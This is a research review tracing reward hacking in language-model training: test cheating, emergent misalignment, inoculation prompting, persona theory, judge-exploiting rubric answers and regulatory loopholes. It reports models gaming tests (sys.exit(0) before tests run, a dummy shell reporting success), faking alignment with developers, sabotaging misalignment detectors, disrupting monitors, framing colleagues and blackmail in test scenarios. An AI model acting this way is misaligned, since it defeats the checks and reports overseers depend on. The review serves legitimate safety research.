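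Many of the prompts stressed the score, but some models cheated often even without that pressure. Repeated feedback on failed tests raised cheating on the conflicting repairs from 33% to 38% on average. For the competition problems, however, one prompt asked only for a function that followed the specification, with no instruction to pass the tests, and GPT-5 and o3 still cheated more than 85% of the time. In the chess task, asking o3 to win at all costs raised its cheating rate only from 72% to 76%, whereas the rate for the earlier o1-preview rose from 16% to 41%. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* suggests that large amounts of training on automatic scores could eventually make models act by default as if the user had said "at all costs", because doing so earns more reward on average.

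Ozer and Nti found that the models' excuses for cheating resembled those that criminologists have recorded from offenders, such as claiming to have had no choice. Among three models that cheated, a history of failure and criticism raised the cheating rate from 68% to 86%, while a threat of shutdown had no effect. The increase is only suggestive, because the researchers had planned to test both kinds of pressure together, and the combined effect was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

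In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar pattern inside three open models. They used everyday stories with no cheating in them to extract a direction in the models' internal activity that tracks how badly a task is going. Activity along this direction rose as failures accumulated before a hack, and moderately suppressing it reduced cheating in one model, Qwen3.6-27B. In GPT-OSS-20B, however, it did not distinguish runs that ended in a hack from those that ended in honest failure.

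The human comparison helps the persona account, since a model that cheats when it is failing may be acting like a stressed programmer. But it does not support the claim that understanding a principle protects it, because people who cheat in exams usually understand the rule too. Later experiments examined the separate question of whether learning to cheat on tests makes a model misbehave more broadly.

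### Preference training did not prevent it

The finished models in these studies were also trained on judgements of their answers. Anthropic lists human feedback and constitutional AI among the methods it used for the Claude 4 models. *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024) describes how an AI judge with access to written safety policies supplied part of the reward for OpenAI's o-series, which includes o3. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 describes a reward based on how sycophantic the model's answers were.

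According to *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), OpenAI had trained GPT-5 against this fault by teaching it to admit its limits or ask for clarification when a task was impossibly large or poorly specified, with imperfect results. GPT-5 improved sharply when it could flag a task for a person, which is consistent with this training, though *ImpossibleBench* did not test whether the training caused the improvement.

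Preference training thus did not reliably prevent reward hacking, even when written policies guided it. The same models had also been through reinforcement learning on automatically scored tasks, so their hacks are not evidence that preference training itself applied strong pressure. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI did not train to reason at length, cheated so rarely on the conflicting software repairs that the researchers had only 13 transcripts to classify. But it was also weaker at programming than GPT-5, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of the extra training. The clearest evidence about the source of the hacking comes from Baker and colleagues, who watched exploits spread while their model was earning reward from tests.

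## November 2025 to February 2026: whether reward hacking stays within a human-like character

A model that learns to cheat on coding tests may learn only a few tricks, or it may start to misbehave more generally. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to harmful behaviour in unrelated situations. In the best-known case, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of insecure code in 2025, and the models then claimed, among other things, that humans should be enslaved.

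In November 2025, Anthropic reported a similar effect from reinforcement learning on coding tasks it had used to train a released model. Three months later, Marks and colleagues set out a theory that suggests such a model has taken on the character of a cheat. If they are right, heavy training on test scores can produce a model that behaves badly, but in ways people would recognize.

### Cheating that spread to other behaviour

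Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment From Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, took a pretrained model and trained it further on a mixture of 99% ordinary pretraining documents and 1% invented ones, such as fake papers and blog posts, that described ways to cheat on coding tests. The team then selected coding tasks from Claude Sonnet 3.7's training where these tricks would work, and ran reinforcement learning on them without altering them.

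One trick was to call sys.exit(0), which ends a program and signals success, before the tests could run. When the model learned to cheat, its misalignment scores rose on every evaluation the team used. It cooperated with simulated hackers, tried to disrupt monitoring systems and shifted blame onto other AI agents. In control runs where the team prevented reward hacking, misalignment stayed at zero.

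According to Anthropic's summary, half of the final model's responses to simple questions such as "What are your goals?" contained reasoning about pretending to share its developer's aims. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes one sample in which the model reasoned that its real goal was to hack Anthropic's servers, then lied that it wanted to help people. When the researchers asked the model to work on the study's own code, it sometimes wrote a deliberately weak tool for detecting misalignment. Rebholz (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking*, reports that this sabotage occurred 12% of the time.

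The coding tasks did not reward any of this misbehaviour. The model generalized to it from its cheating. The tilt formula does not cover such spillover from one kind of prompt to another.

The blogger thezvi reports in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment* that when hacks worked only half the time, the effect was roughly half as large. Removing the hacking examples from the training data did not help, apparently because the remaining examples still contained enough evidence of the behaviour.

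The invented documents make the result less natural than it first appears. Yudelson and Ivanov (2026), in *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, say that Anthropic reportedly struggled to get Claude to discover hacks without documents or prompts describing them. But similar material could enter ordinary training data by accident, and a small amount may be enough. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that a very small amount of cheating in the example answers led reinforcement learning to produce hacking in models that otherwise resisted it. Such examples make an exploit more common when reinforcement learning begins, so training needs fewer episodes to find and reinforce it.

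### What chat training repaired

The team also trained the hacking model with RLHF on standard chat prompts, which makes this one of the few direct comparisons between preference training and training on test scores. The model then behaved well on chat-like evaluations, but it remained misaligned on agentic tasks and still sabotaged research code.

More varied RLHF, which included agentic scenarios, did work, so the chat version probably failed because its prompts covered too few situations, rather than because preference training is simply weaker. thezvi argues that such repairs work only in situations the training covers, so they are a poor long-term strategy if a developer cannot anticipate every kind of task. Preference training was strong enough to change behaviour on the prompts it covered, but the change did not spread as readily as the original misbehaviour had.

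This asymmetry counts against the idea that preference training selects one consistent character. People who are honest in conversation are usually less likely to sabotage a colleague's work, so selecting an honest persona in chat should have helped with the coding tasks too. The model may have learned to show different characters in different settings, or chat training may have taught it only what to say.

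Either way, a developer who mainly talks to a model could easily miss the problem. Anthropic acknowledged in a later assessment of cybersecurity incidents that its pre-release audits had not indicated misalignment as severe as the incidents revealed. The reward-seeker that the company deliberately trained in *Training a misaligned reward seeker* was also hard to identify from normal behavioural evaluations.

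### Inoculation prompting

One surprising remedy was to give the model permission to cheat. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar et al., 2025) describes the general method, which is to change the training prompts so that they explicitly ask for the unwanted behaviour. For example, if the training answers contain code that passes only the supplied tests, the developer rewrites the prompt to request that kind of code. After training, the developer removes the request, and the model shows less of the behaviour than it would have if trained on the original prompts.

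Anthropic's team tried five additions to the system prompt during reinforcement learning. One began "Please reward hack whenever you get the opportunity", followed by an explanation that this would help the researchers understand their environments. The model kept hacking, but most of the broader misbehaviour disappeared. Particle News' *Anthropic study ties reward hacking to broad misalignment* reports that final misalignment fell by about 75% to 90%, even with hacking rates above 99%. Telling the model instead that its task was just to make the grading script pass worked as well. Anthropic preferred this milder wording because the explicit request taught the model to hack more often.

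The Decoder reports that models strictly warned not to hack became far more misaligned once they had learned to hack anyway. It also reports that Anthropic already uses inoculation when it trains Claude.

Marks and colleagues explain the difference by asking what an action implies about the person who performs it. A child praised for bullying learns to be a bully, but a child praised for playing a bully in a school play learns to act. In the same way, cheating against instructions suggests a dishonest character, while cheating on request suggests an obedient one.

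This is strong evidence that optimization pressure isn't the whole explanation. The tests rewarded the same hacks with and without permission, and the model used them almost all the time in both cases, but its behaviour elsewhere was very different. The single sentence giving permission changed what the model learned from the reward, which makes sense if the model understood that sentence much as a person would.

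The method has practical limits. Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation works best with the prompts that most strongly elicit the bad behaviour before training. Anthropic adds that training for more passes through the data sometimes weakened the effect. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested a related method in midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training. After fine-tuning on risky advice, one model trained this way gave misaligned answers on other subjects 17% of the time, compared with 41% without the method.

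Inoculation may also leave behind bad behaviour that some prompts can bring back. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code while a system prompt called it a malicious, evil assistant. The resulting models later misbehaved under several other system prompts, including a benign one. The original GPT-4.1 and models trained on secure code did not misbehave in this way under those prompts. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) treats the inoculation phrase as a learned trigger, because restoring it or a close paraphrase can reactivate the harmful behaviour.

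Oliver Habryka, whom thezvi quotes, raises the more basic objection that a developer can permit cheating in game-like training tasks but cannot tell a model that cheating is fine on work that matters. Inoculation limits the damage that hacking does to the rest of a model's behaviour but does not stop the hacking.

### Attempts to repeat the result

Outside researchers have reproduced the hacking more reliably than the misalignment. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), working at the UK AI Security Institute, repeated Anthropic's experiment with four open models from the OLMo 3 and GPT-OSS families. They taught the models about the hacks through either invented documents or a system prompt that also told the models not to use them.

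With the system prompt, every model learned to hack at most settings of the KL penalty. The largest coefficient in this comparison was 0.02, which corresponds to a tilt strength of 50. At that strength, the formula implies that the penalty gives almost no protection against a hack that turns failure into success, even allowing for how the algorithm rescales rewards. With documents alone, only the OLMo models learned to hack.

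The table gives the rates of misbehaviour for some of the most misaligned models. The last column averages six tests, including the two shown.

| Model | Source of knowledge about hacks | Framed a colleague | Disrupted a monitor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B, first run | Documents | 65% | 4% | 12.8% |
| OLMo 7B, second run | Documents | 39% | 10% | 10.0% |
| OLMo 32B, first run | Documents | 25% | 9% | 6.3% |
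| OLMo 32B, second run | Documents | 15% | 15% | 5.7% |
| OLMo 32B | System prompt | 27% | 7% | 6.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | System prompt | 4% | 18% | 4.1% |

The effect was narrower than the average suggests. In the worst case, one of the six tests, framing a colleague, accounted for 65 of the 77 percentage points. Some of the misalignment may not have come from hacking, because the documents alone raised the average for two of the four models before any reinforcement learning. OLMo 7B also drifted slightly towards misalignment in runs where hacking was impossible, which makes its high score harder to interpret.

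Inoculation did not clearly work either. Golechha and colleagues tried six versions of the system prompt on OLMo 7B, and the model framed colleagues and disrupted monitors most often with inoculation prompts. The experiment was small, with one run per prompt, so it weakens confidence in inoculation for other models but does not contradict Anthropic's result for its own.

They also found that, in two runs that differed only in the KL penalty, the model with the heavier penalty hacked about as often but more often left the hack out of its written reasoning. The researchers suspect that such a model has memorized the hack, and that hacking without reasoning about it spreads less to other behaviour. Two runs cannot establish this, but they are a reason not to assume that a stronger penalty makes a model easier to oversee.

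Yudelson and Ivanov found even less misalignment. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B on many kinds of hackable coding tasks, without documents about hacking or a KL penalty. Both models came to hack often, including on unfamiliar tasks. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning, and in one environment it replaced the computer's command shell with a dummy program that always reported success. But both models scored about zero on Anthropic's six misalignment tests, except that Kimi sometimes disrupted a monitor, as it had before training.

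Partway through training, the researchers told the models that cheating was profoundly unsafe and completely unacceptable. The hacking rate fell briefly and then recovered, and the models' reasoning never mentioned the warning. This result conflicts with Anthropic's finding that warnings increase misalignment. It also fits poorly with the view that reward hacking stays within a human-like character, since a person who broke such an emphatic rule would probably at least notice doing so.

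The same two models did become broadly misaligned when the researchers fine-tuned them on harmful example answers, so they are not immune. Yudelson and Ivanov think reinforcement learning taught the models a set of tricks and a slight tendency to use them, rather than giving them a new character. They caution that their training may have been too short or too focused on software to cause broad misalignment. A commenter on their post adds that several earlier attempts to produce emergent misalignment through reward hacking failed and went unpublished. If so, the published results overstate how often it happens.

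### The persona selection model

In the persona account of Marks and colleagues, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and post-training refines one of them, the Assistant, with whom users mainly interact. To predict the effect of a training example, they ask what sort of character would answer the prompt that way, and expect the Assistant to become more like that character.

The first kind of evidence comes from how models generalize. Someone who inserts security holes into a stranger's program is more likely than others to be malicious, so training on such code should make the Assistant more malicious. In a more harmless example, a model trained to use archaic names for birds later said that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century. Training on descriptions can work as well as training on answers. Researchers trained one model on statements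 that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German, and the model responded in German when told to play Pangolin, though it had seen no examples of this behaviour.

The second kind of evidence comes from the behaviour of finished assistants. A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about a secret goal, the model completed the phrase with making paperclips, a standard goal of dangerous AIs in stories. Post-training is very unlikely to have rewarded either answer, but pretraining text contains many descriptions of people wearing blazers and AIs making paperclips.

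The third kind comes from interpretability research, which studies a network's internal activity. Researchers often use sparse autoencoders, programs that break this activity into features that each tend to represent one concept. Autoencoders trained on a base model usually work on its post-trained version too, which suggests that the two use mostly the same concepts. In GPT-4o, a "toxic persona" feature that responds to quotations from morally questionable characters also controls emergent misalignment, so amplifying it makes the model behave worse and suppressing it makes the model behave better.

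There is similar evidence for the Assistant itself. Lu and colleagues found a direction in several models' internal activity that tracks how Assistant-like the current character is. The same direction exists in the base models, where it appears to represent helpful, professional people. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) followed four personas through 17 checkpoints of OLMo 3's pretraining and found that the directions representing them appeared early and stayed stable.

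Marks and colleagues caution that features inherited from pretraining may be easier for people to interpret than features a model learns during post-training. If so, researchers will mostly find inherited ones, and the evidence from interpretability will favour the theory more than it should.

One reader also questioned the evidence from generalization, arguing that the theory could have explained the opposite result equally well. Most people who write insecure code are careless, not evil, the reader said, so a model that stayed well-meaning after training on it would also have seemed to act like a typical human author. One of the post's three authors replied that the training examples looked deliberate. He estimated that about a sixth of them gave every user full access to a file for no reason. He also said that the model should be compared with itself before training, so a rise in malice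 would support the theory even if the rate stayed low.

A small calculation supports part of this reply. Suppose only one author in 1,000 is malicious, and a malicious author is 1% more likely than a careless one to produce each training example. After 1,000 independent examples, the odds of malice have grown about 21,000-fold, to 21 to one, so the initial rarity of malice matters little after enough examples. But if a malicious author were 1% less likely to produce each example, the conclusion would reverse, and such a small difference is hard to measure in advance. The calculation also counts against the strictest version of the theory, because a Bayesian update would leave little doubt that the author is malicious, yet emergently misaligned models misbehave only some of the time.

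Predictions made before an experiment would be more convincing. *Story Imprinting* (2026) comes closer to this by fine-tuning a model only on third-person stories about people. In one set, helpful and friendly characters talk about crows in response to a trigger. The assistant picked up such traits, although the stories contained nothing about it. This is hard to explain unless the model represents the assistant partly as another character of the same kind.

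### The hacking model as a cheating character

Under the persona selection model, learning to reward hack gave Anthropic's model the character of someone who cheats, and its other misdeeds were things such a person might do. Its reasoning about hacking its developer's servers supports this reading, because no coding test rewarded that goal, but a villain in a story about AI might have it. The effect of giving the model permission to hack also fits, because people judge a cheat differently when the rules allow cheating.

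This reading keeps part of the mild view, since training on test scores would still select among characters from pretraining. A human-like character is easier to predict than an alien one, but it isn't necessarily safer, because training might select one that understands its instructions and ignores them.

The open-model experiments suggest that reward hacking doesn't always turn the Assistant into a cheat, since Kimi and GPT-OSS didn't show other signs of bad character. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports an intermediate case. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic examples of cheating on tests, and it scored 0% on the main misalignment evaluation. But the toxic persona feature became more active, though less so than in models trained on bad advice or insecure code. Hacking may therefore push a model towards a bad character, but not always far enough to change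 its behaviour elsewhere.

Another possible explanation, suggested by a commenter on *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, is that pretraining data now includes examples of coding assistants that cheat on tests but are otherwise harmless, so a model that learns to cheat may come to resemble them. This could apply to Kimi but probably not to GPT-OSS. The persona account could then explain why broad misalignment is sometimes absent. But because it could explain either outcome, it needs an independent way to tell which character a model has adopted.

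### Goals outside any persona

A competing interpretation is that some of a model's goal-directed behaviour does not belong to any character it plays. Reinforcement learning can produce such behaviour in other systems. Networks that started with random weights have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without human games to imitate, so their skill cannot have come from personas.

Marks and colleagues describe a range of views about language models. At one end is the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, in which the network has its own alien goals and plays the Assistant only when this serves them. At the other end is the view that the network is like an operating system or a simulation engine, and only the characters it simulates have goals. Between these is the "router" view, in which post-training adds a simple mechanism that chooses which persona to show.

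A router could pursue a goal that no persona has. Suppose a developer trains a model to keep users talking. The network might learn to switch personas whenever a user loses interest, which would look like a drive for engagement even though none of the personas cared about it. Deception could arise in the same way. If training rewards a model for denying knowledge of the 2024 Olympics, the model might switch to a persona whose knowledge ends in 2020. That persona would answer honestly, but the system as a whole would mislead the user.

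In reward hacking, a router might select an honest engineer for problems the model can solve and a cheat for those it can't, because this combination passes the most tests. It might also select a polite assistant in conversation and a saboteur in coding tasks, which would explain why chat training fixed the model's behaviour in conversation but not in coding tasks. Nobody has shown that Anthropic's model worked this way. But if it did, an accurate description of the Assistant's character would not be enough to predict the model's behaviour.

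Two tests on Claude models give conflicting evidence about these views. When researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat format, it treated the request as part of a data file and continued the file, much as a base model would. This is evidence against a hidden agent that pursues its goals everywhere. But in the other test, the text described a coin flip, where heads led to a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 liked and tails to one it disliked. Asked to continue the user's side of the text, the model gave heads an 88% chance and tails 1%, while its base model usually gave each about half.

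So the Assistant's preferences affected text that the Assistant was not writing. A shoggoth might have adopted those preferences, or the Assistant's traits might have leaked into other characters. Marks and colleagues think such observations do little to settle which explanation is right.

Evidence from training runs is also mixed. In a comment on *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, an OpenAI researcher quotes a company study that found no instance of a misaligned persona in a model that sometimes took misaligned actions during reinforcement learning. This suggests that bad behaviour under reinforcement learning need not involve a bad character, but it doesn't show that the model had goals outside every persona. Like Kimi and GPT-OSS, it may have learned habits that apply mainly to scored tasks.

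### What more post-training might do

Marks and colleagues give two reasons why personas might explain most of an assistant's behaviour, and they expect the growth of post-training to affect each differently. The first, which they consider poorly understood, is that post-training may mostly draw out abilities the base model already has. In support of this, one study found that language models struggle to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, but another found that small models learned to solve hard chess puzzles, apparently from scratch. They expect this reason to weaken, since much more post-training would give models more opportunities to develop goals outside any persona and make them less like their base models.

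The second reason is that training tends to reuse what a network already has. A network that can simulate helpful people needs only a small change to become a helpful assistant, whereas becoming a new kind of agent would require a much larger one. More training would not necessarily alter this, but the tendency might not hold if developers trained models for work unlike anything people do, such as running hundreds of factories directly from sensor readings. On the other hand, each generation of assistants adds text about AI assistants to the next generation's training data, which gives later models a more detailed character to reuse.

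Post-training grew substantially in 2025, but the three researchers did not find that the theory became a worse predictor that year. They based this on their impression of the models they work with rather than on measurements. They think the theory could remain as useful as it has been or become substantially less useful.

The commenter who cited *AI 2027* pressed them on this point. In that scenario, once training for agency uses more compute than pretraining, it gradually distorts the Assistant's character instead of replacing it with another. They asked whether this meant that personas would explain less of the model's behaviour or that the Assistant itself would become worse. The commenter answered that it would be the same Assistant throughout. But the commenter added that the distinction between the Assistant and the network was already breaking down at that stage, because reinforcement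 learning had made the model so different from a text predictor.

Published figures do not show that this crossover in compute has happened, but the scenario's account of the distortion is useful even if it has not. Training for agency could change what the words in the model's self-description mean without changing the words themselves. An assistant that still calls itself honest might come to think that a convenient turn of phrase is not a lie, or that being helpful sometimes outweighs being honest. People make the same excuses, so this drift could begin within a human-like character. With enough further reward for results, the assistant could come to use "honest" in a sense that no person would accept.

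## 2026: written principles as the thing being optimized

When an AI judge scores answers against written principles, those principles become part of the reward. A model can then learn to exploit gaps in their wording, much as models learn to exploit gaps in coding tests. Several 2026 experiments measured how soon a judge's scores stop tracking answer quality, and whether better judges or better-written principles help.

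### How a written standard becomes a score

Most of these experiments use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for answers to one particular prompt. A constitution is more general, but the judge's job is similar, since it has to read ordinary language and decide whether an answer satisfies it. In the version that Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied at the data company Scale AI, the score is

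reward = weight of the criteria that the judge marks as met / total weight of all criteria

Suppose a rubric for a question about a painkiller gives 3 points for stating the maximum dose and warning against alcohol, and 1 point for advising a visit to a doctor if the pain continues. An answer that gives the dose and mentions the doctor, but not alcohol, should earn 1 of the 4 points, a score of 0.25. A judge that overlooks the "and" would award the 3 points for the dose alone and give the answer a full score of 1.

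A judge can misapply a written principle. Even if the judge makes no mistakes, the trained model can lose the principle's meaning, because good and bad answers may both satisfy its wording.

### Judges that give too much credit

Mahmoud and colleagues trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions. Some runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and others a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models graded the same answers without affecting training. Every 25 steps, the team took the criteria that the judge had just begun to credit and calculated how much of their weight all three panel members rejected.

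| Questions | Judge in training | New credit that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | Weak | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | Weak | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medical | Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Strong | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two-thirds of what the model was newly learning was how to exploit the judge's mistakes. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the model's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge was still improving on HealthBench when its run ended. Larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited the weak judge to about the same degree.

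The judges made mistakes that a tired human examiner might make. In 36% of cases, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, as with the missing alcohol warning. In 35%, it credited something the answer had only implied or had left out. In the other 29%, it accepted a related idea or the right general topic in place of the specific claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. Training teaches the model to write answers that exploit these errors consistently.

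The team also sampled answers from the model with the rubric in its system prompt, then measured how likely it was to write those answers without the rubric. With the weak judge, the two kinds of answer grew more alike until the middle of the run, then stopped converging or moved apart, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores. The judge's own scores kept rising almost to the end. So the model could still write better answers with the rubric than without it, which is fairly direct evidence that the reward no longer tracked the model's understanding of the rubric.

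Real judges have many faults at once, which makes it hard to tell what a model is exploiting. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) therefore planted known faults in a judge. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with a judge that added half a point whenever an answer contained a chosen feature, and they recorded the score without the bonus separately. The features were certain words, phrases of blessing, praise of the answer itself, and a particular layout.

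The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings. Exploitation began between step 68 and step 478, and in most runs the feature then spread quickly. On instruction-following tasks, the favoured words began to spread at about step 116, the layout at step 301 and self-praise at step 478. Features that already often accompanied good answers spread sooner, because the genuine reward reinforced them too. The covariance result for sycophancy implies the same thing.

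The damage could be large. Training without a bonus for self-praise raised the 4-billion-parameter model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with one lowered it to 36.1. Wang and colleagues found no exploitation in the two remaining settings, which involved blessings and layout. They suspect the features were too rare for the model to find in the time available, which fits the earlier calculations about rare exploits.

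### Correct grading of an incomplete rubric

A stronger judge helps a great deal with misapplied criteria, but it can't add criteria missing from the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues asked their panel of judges to compare the medical model trained with the strong judge to the model before that training. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it judged the answers without the rubric.

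On seven-point scales, the trained model gained about one point for completeness but lost 2.9 for conciseness, 1.1 for relevance and 0.9 for factual correctness. The rubrics help explain this, since about 90% of their weight went to things an answer should contain and less than 9% to avoiding errors or unwanted material. Listing the facts that belong in a good answer is much easier than listing all the ways it could become bloated or misleading.

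The evidence for this explanation is correlational, each setting had only one training run, and the judges on the panel are themselves language models with their own biases. Still, the trained model optimized for the written criteria rather than overall quality. Stronger judging wouldn't have prevented this, although it roughly halved the decline in overall quality on the medical questions and reduced it by more on the science ones.

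One easy countermeasure is to make the scoring less predictable. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random selection of criteria from the reward at each training step, and works best when it removes 30% to 50% of them. Scores from a stronger judge rose by up to 3% on a hard version of HealthBench and up to 7% on ResearchQA, a set of research questions, which is a modest gain. The method can't reward a quality that is missing from the full list of criteria.

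*RubricArmor* (2026) instead revises the rubric before training starts, by simulating how a model might exploit it and adding criteria that would catch the resulting defects. The argument for doing this early is that a rubric revised during training responds only to tricks the model has already used. This is sensible, but the simulation has to anticipate the tricks.

### An illustration: honesty against kindness

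A constitution adds a further difficulty, because its principles can conflict. The numbers in this illustration are invented. Suppose a constitution asks an assistant to be honest and to be kind. A user is about to send a first novel to publishers and wants an opinion, but the plot collapses halfway through. The assistant might give any of these replies:

- A candid reply explains the problem gently and suggests a remedy.
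- A flattering reply praises the prose and leaves out the plot.
- An evasive reply promises complete honesty, praises the prose, and remarks that any draft can be improved.

The judge awards up to one point for each principle. The candid reply gets 1.0 for honesty and 0.6 for kindness, because criticism stings. The flattering reply gets 0.4 and 1.0. The evasive reply gets 0.9 and 1.0, because the judge takes the promise and the vague remark for candour. If the reference model gives these replies 80%, 19% and 1% of the time, the tilt formula yields:

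| Tilt strength | Candid | Flattering | Evasive | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 19% | 1% | 0 |
| 1 | 83% | 16% | 1% | 0.004 |
| 5 | 87% | 8% | 5% | 0.09 |
| 10 | 78% | 3% | 20% | 0.5 |
| 20 | 17% | under 0.1% | 83% | 3.4 |

Weak pressure improves the assistant. At a tilt of 5, it flatters less than half as often, and a developer who tested it there would reasonably conclude that it balances the two principles well. At a tilt of about 15, the evasive reply overtakes the candid one. At 20, the evasive reply dominates, although the model has moved only 3.4 nats, less than Ziegler and colleagues allowed in 2019.

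Correcting the judge works far better than ranking honesty above kindness. If honesty counts double, the evasive reply still scores higher than the candid one, so the crossover only moves to a tilt of about 22. If the judge instead scores the evasive reply's honesty correctly, at 0.4, the candid reply makes up more than 99% of answers at a tilt of 20. Strong pressure towards a sound reading of the principles is then harmless and even useful.

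### Regulations that a simulator patches

Laws have long had the same problem with wording. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) studies models trying to do well under written regulations in 72 simulated environments. Thirty-two are based on real rules with documented loopholes, such as those for airline tickets, drug patents and insider trading, with the later amendments removed. Another 20 contain planted loopholes, and the last 20 move those loopholes into invented worlds.

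The model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, read the regulation and the scoring rules and wrote a plan in prose. Gemini 3 Flash then identified the actions in the plan, simulated their consequences and computed a score. The model had no access to the list of possible actions or the rules of the simulation. Whenever a plan succeeded through a loophole, Gemini wrote a patch to close it, which appeared alongside the regulation in the next prompt. Any plan that violated a patch scored zero.

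On the historical rules, the plans exploited 61.25% of the loopholes that real amendments had closed, and 90.85% of the plans matched at least one such amendment. In the airline case, a single plan matched nine of the ten amendments. Its recommendations included booking a cheap connecting flight and leaving at the stopover, carrying only hand luggage, and keeping frequent-flyer accounts off such bookings. When asked to review its strategies, the model flagged only 37% of the loopholes as exploitative.

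These figures are weaker evidence about optimization pressure than they seem. The untrained model, sampled the same number of times without patches, found 53.75% of the historical loopholes, and it did better than the trained model in the invented worlds (60.6% against 52.1%). Training had a clearer advantage over repeatedly prompting the untrained model with the growing list of patches, which found 42.81%. The main experiment allowed 60 attempts per environment, too few to discover anything rare.

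A KL penalty made little difference. In three of the environments, the model found 70% of the known loopholes without a penalty and between 67% and 73% with one, at tilt strengths from 1,000 down to 2. This would be expected if the starting model already proposes most of these strategies, because a penalty for moving away from it would do little to prevent them.

Patching worked poorly because many patches banned the visible form of an exploit but left its mechanism alone, a problem that matters to anyone writing principles. In five longer runs of 100 updates, scores mostly peaked early, but new loopholes kept accumulating. Later plans often used the same trick, reworded to fit the patches.

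The setting differs from an assistant's training on its own constitution in several ways. Liu and colleagues rewarded the outcome under the rules and asked the model to pursue a high score. A traveller who asks for the cheapest legal fare may be happy with the stopover trick, so a model that finds it is arguably reading the request as a person would. A judge applying a constitution can mark down a loophole it detects. An assistant also has to apply its principles later, often without the text in its context.

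The low rate of self-recognition is still a concern for that kind of training, because if a judge shares the trained model's blind spots, it will reward the loopholes that both miss. In the coding experiments of Ozer and Nti, models nearly always recognized the conflict between the test and the specification. Here the model missed most of its own loopholes, especially those that depended on vague procedures or on how institutions interact, although some of the plans it didn't flag may not be objectionable.

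### Reasons in place of bare rules

On 21 January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude that tries to explain the purpose of its principles. According to Fortune (2026), the older method used a list of separate principles, such as choosing the least racist or sexist response. When announcing the change, Anthropic argued that models can use good judgement in unfamiliar situations only if they understand why people want certain behaviour, but it acknowledged that specific rules can make a model more predictable.

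*Claude's Constitution* (2026) also explains Anthropic's decision to build a technology it considers dangerous, presenting it as a bet that powerful AI is coming anyway and that safety-focused developers should be at the front. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that some firm prohibitions remain, including one on helping with biological weapons. Azar also reports that Anthropic uses the text directly in training, both to create data and to rank responses, so models learn from it partly through a judge.

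Including reasons in the principles could help with both ways of losing the meaning. If the principles say that honesty is supposed to leave people with an accurate picture, a judge can use that reason to mark down the evasive reply about the novel, and a model can apply it to cases no list covers. But a judge has more room for error when it assesses good judgement than when it checks a firm rule.

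The best published evidence in favour comes from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which used fictional scenarios designed to lead a model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a colleague. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22% of the time. Fine-tuning on roughly 10,000 examples of an assistant not doing so in very similar scenarios reduced the rate only to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%.

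A smaller set of examples, in which a user faced the dilemma and the assistant gave advice, did at least as well and looked much less like the test. Before training, Claude rewrote each reply with the relevant part of the constitution in view. The rate was about 1% with this rewriting, compared with 19% without it. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, and the benefit of the documents persisted through later reinforcement learning for harmlessness.

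This is good evidence that examples generalize better when they include explanations. It doesn't compare a constitution of reasons with a constitution of rules, and the rewriting may have improved the examples in other ways. The later reinforcement learning also trained the model in the same direction as the documents. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to reward hack where its training encourages it.

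Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested that harder case. They gave each GPT-OSS 20B model one of three constitutions with the same five rules, including avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation. One constitution gave no reasons for the rules, another said they applied because the constitution assigned them, and the third derived them from loyalty to America. They trained the models on synthetic documents, then on example answers, and then with reinforcement learning in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged whether answers followed the constitution.

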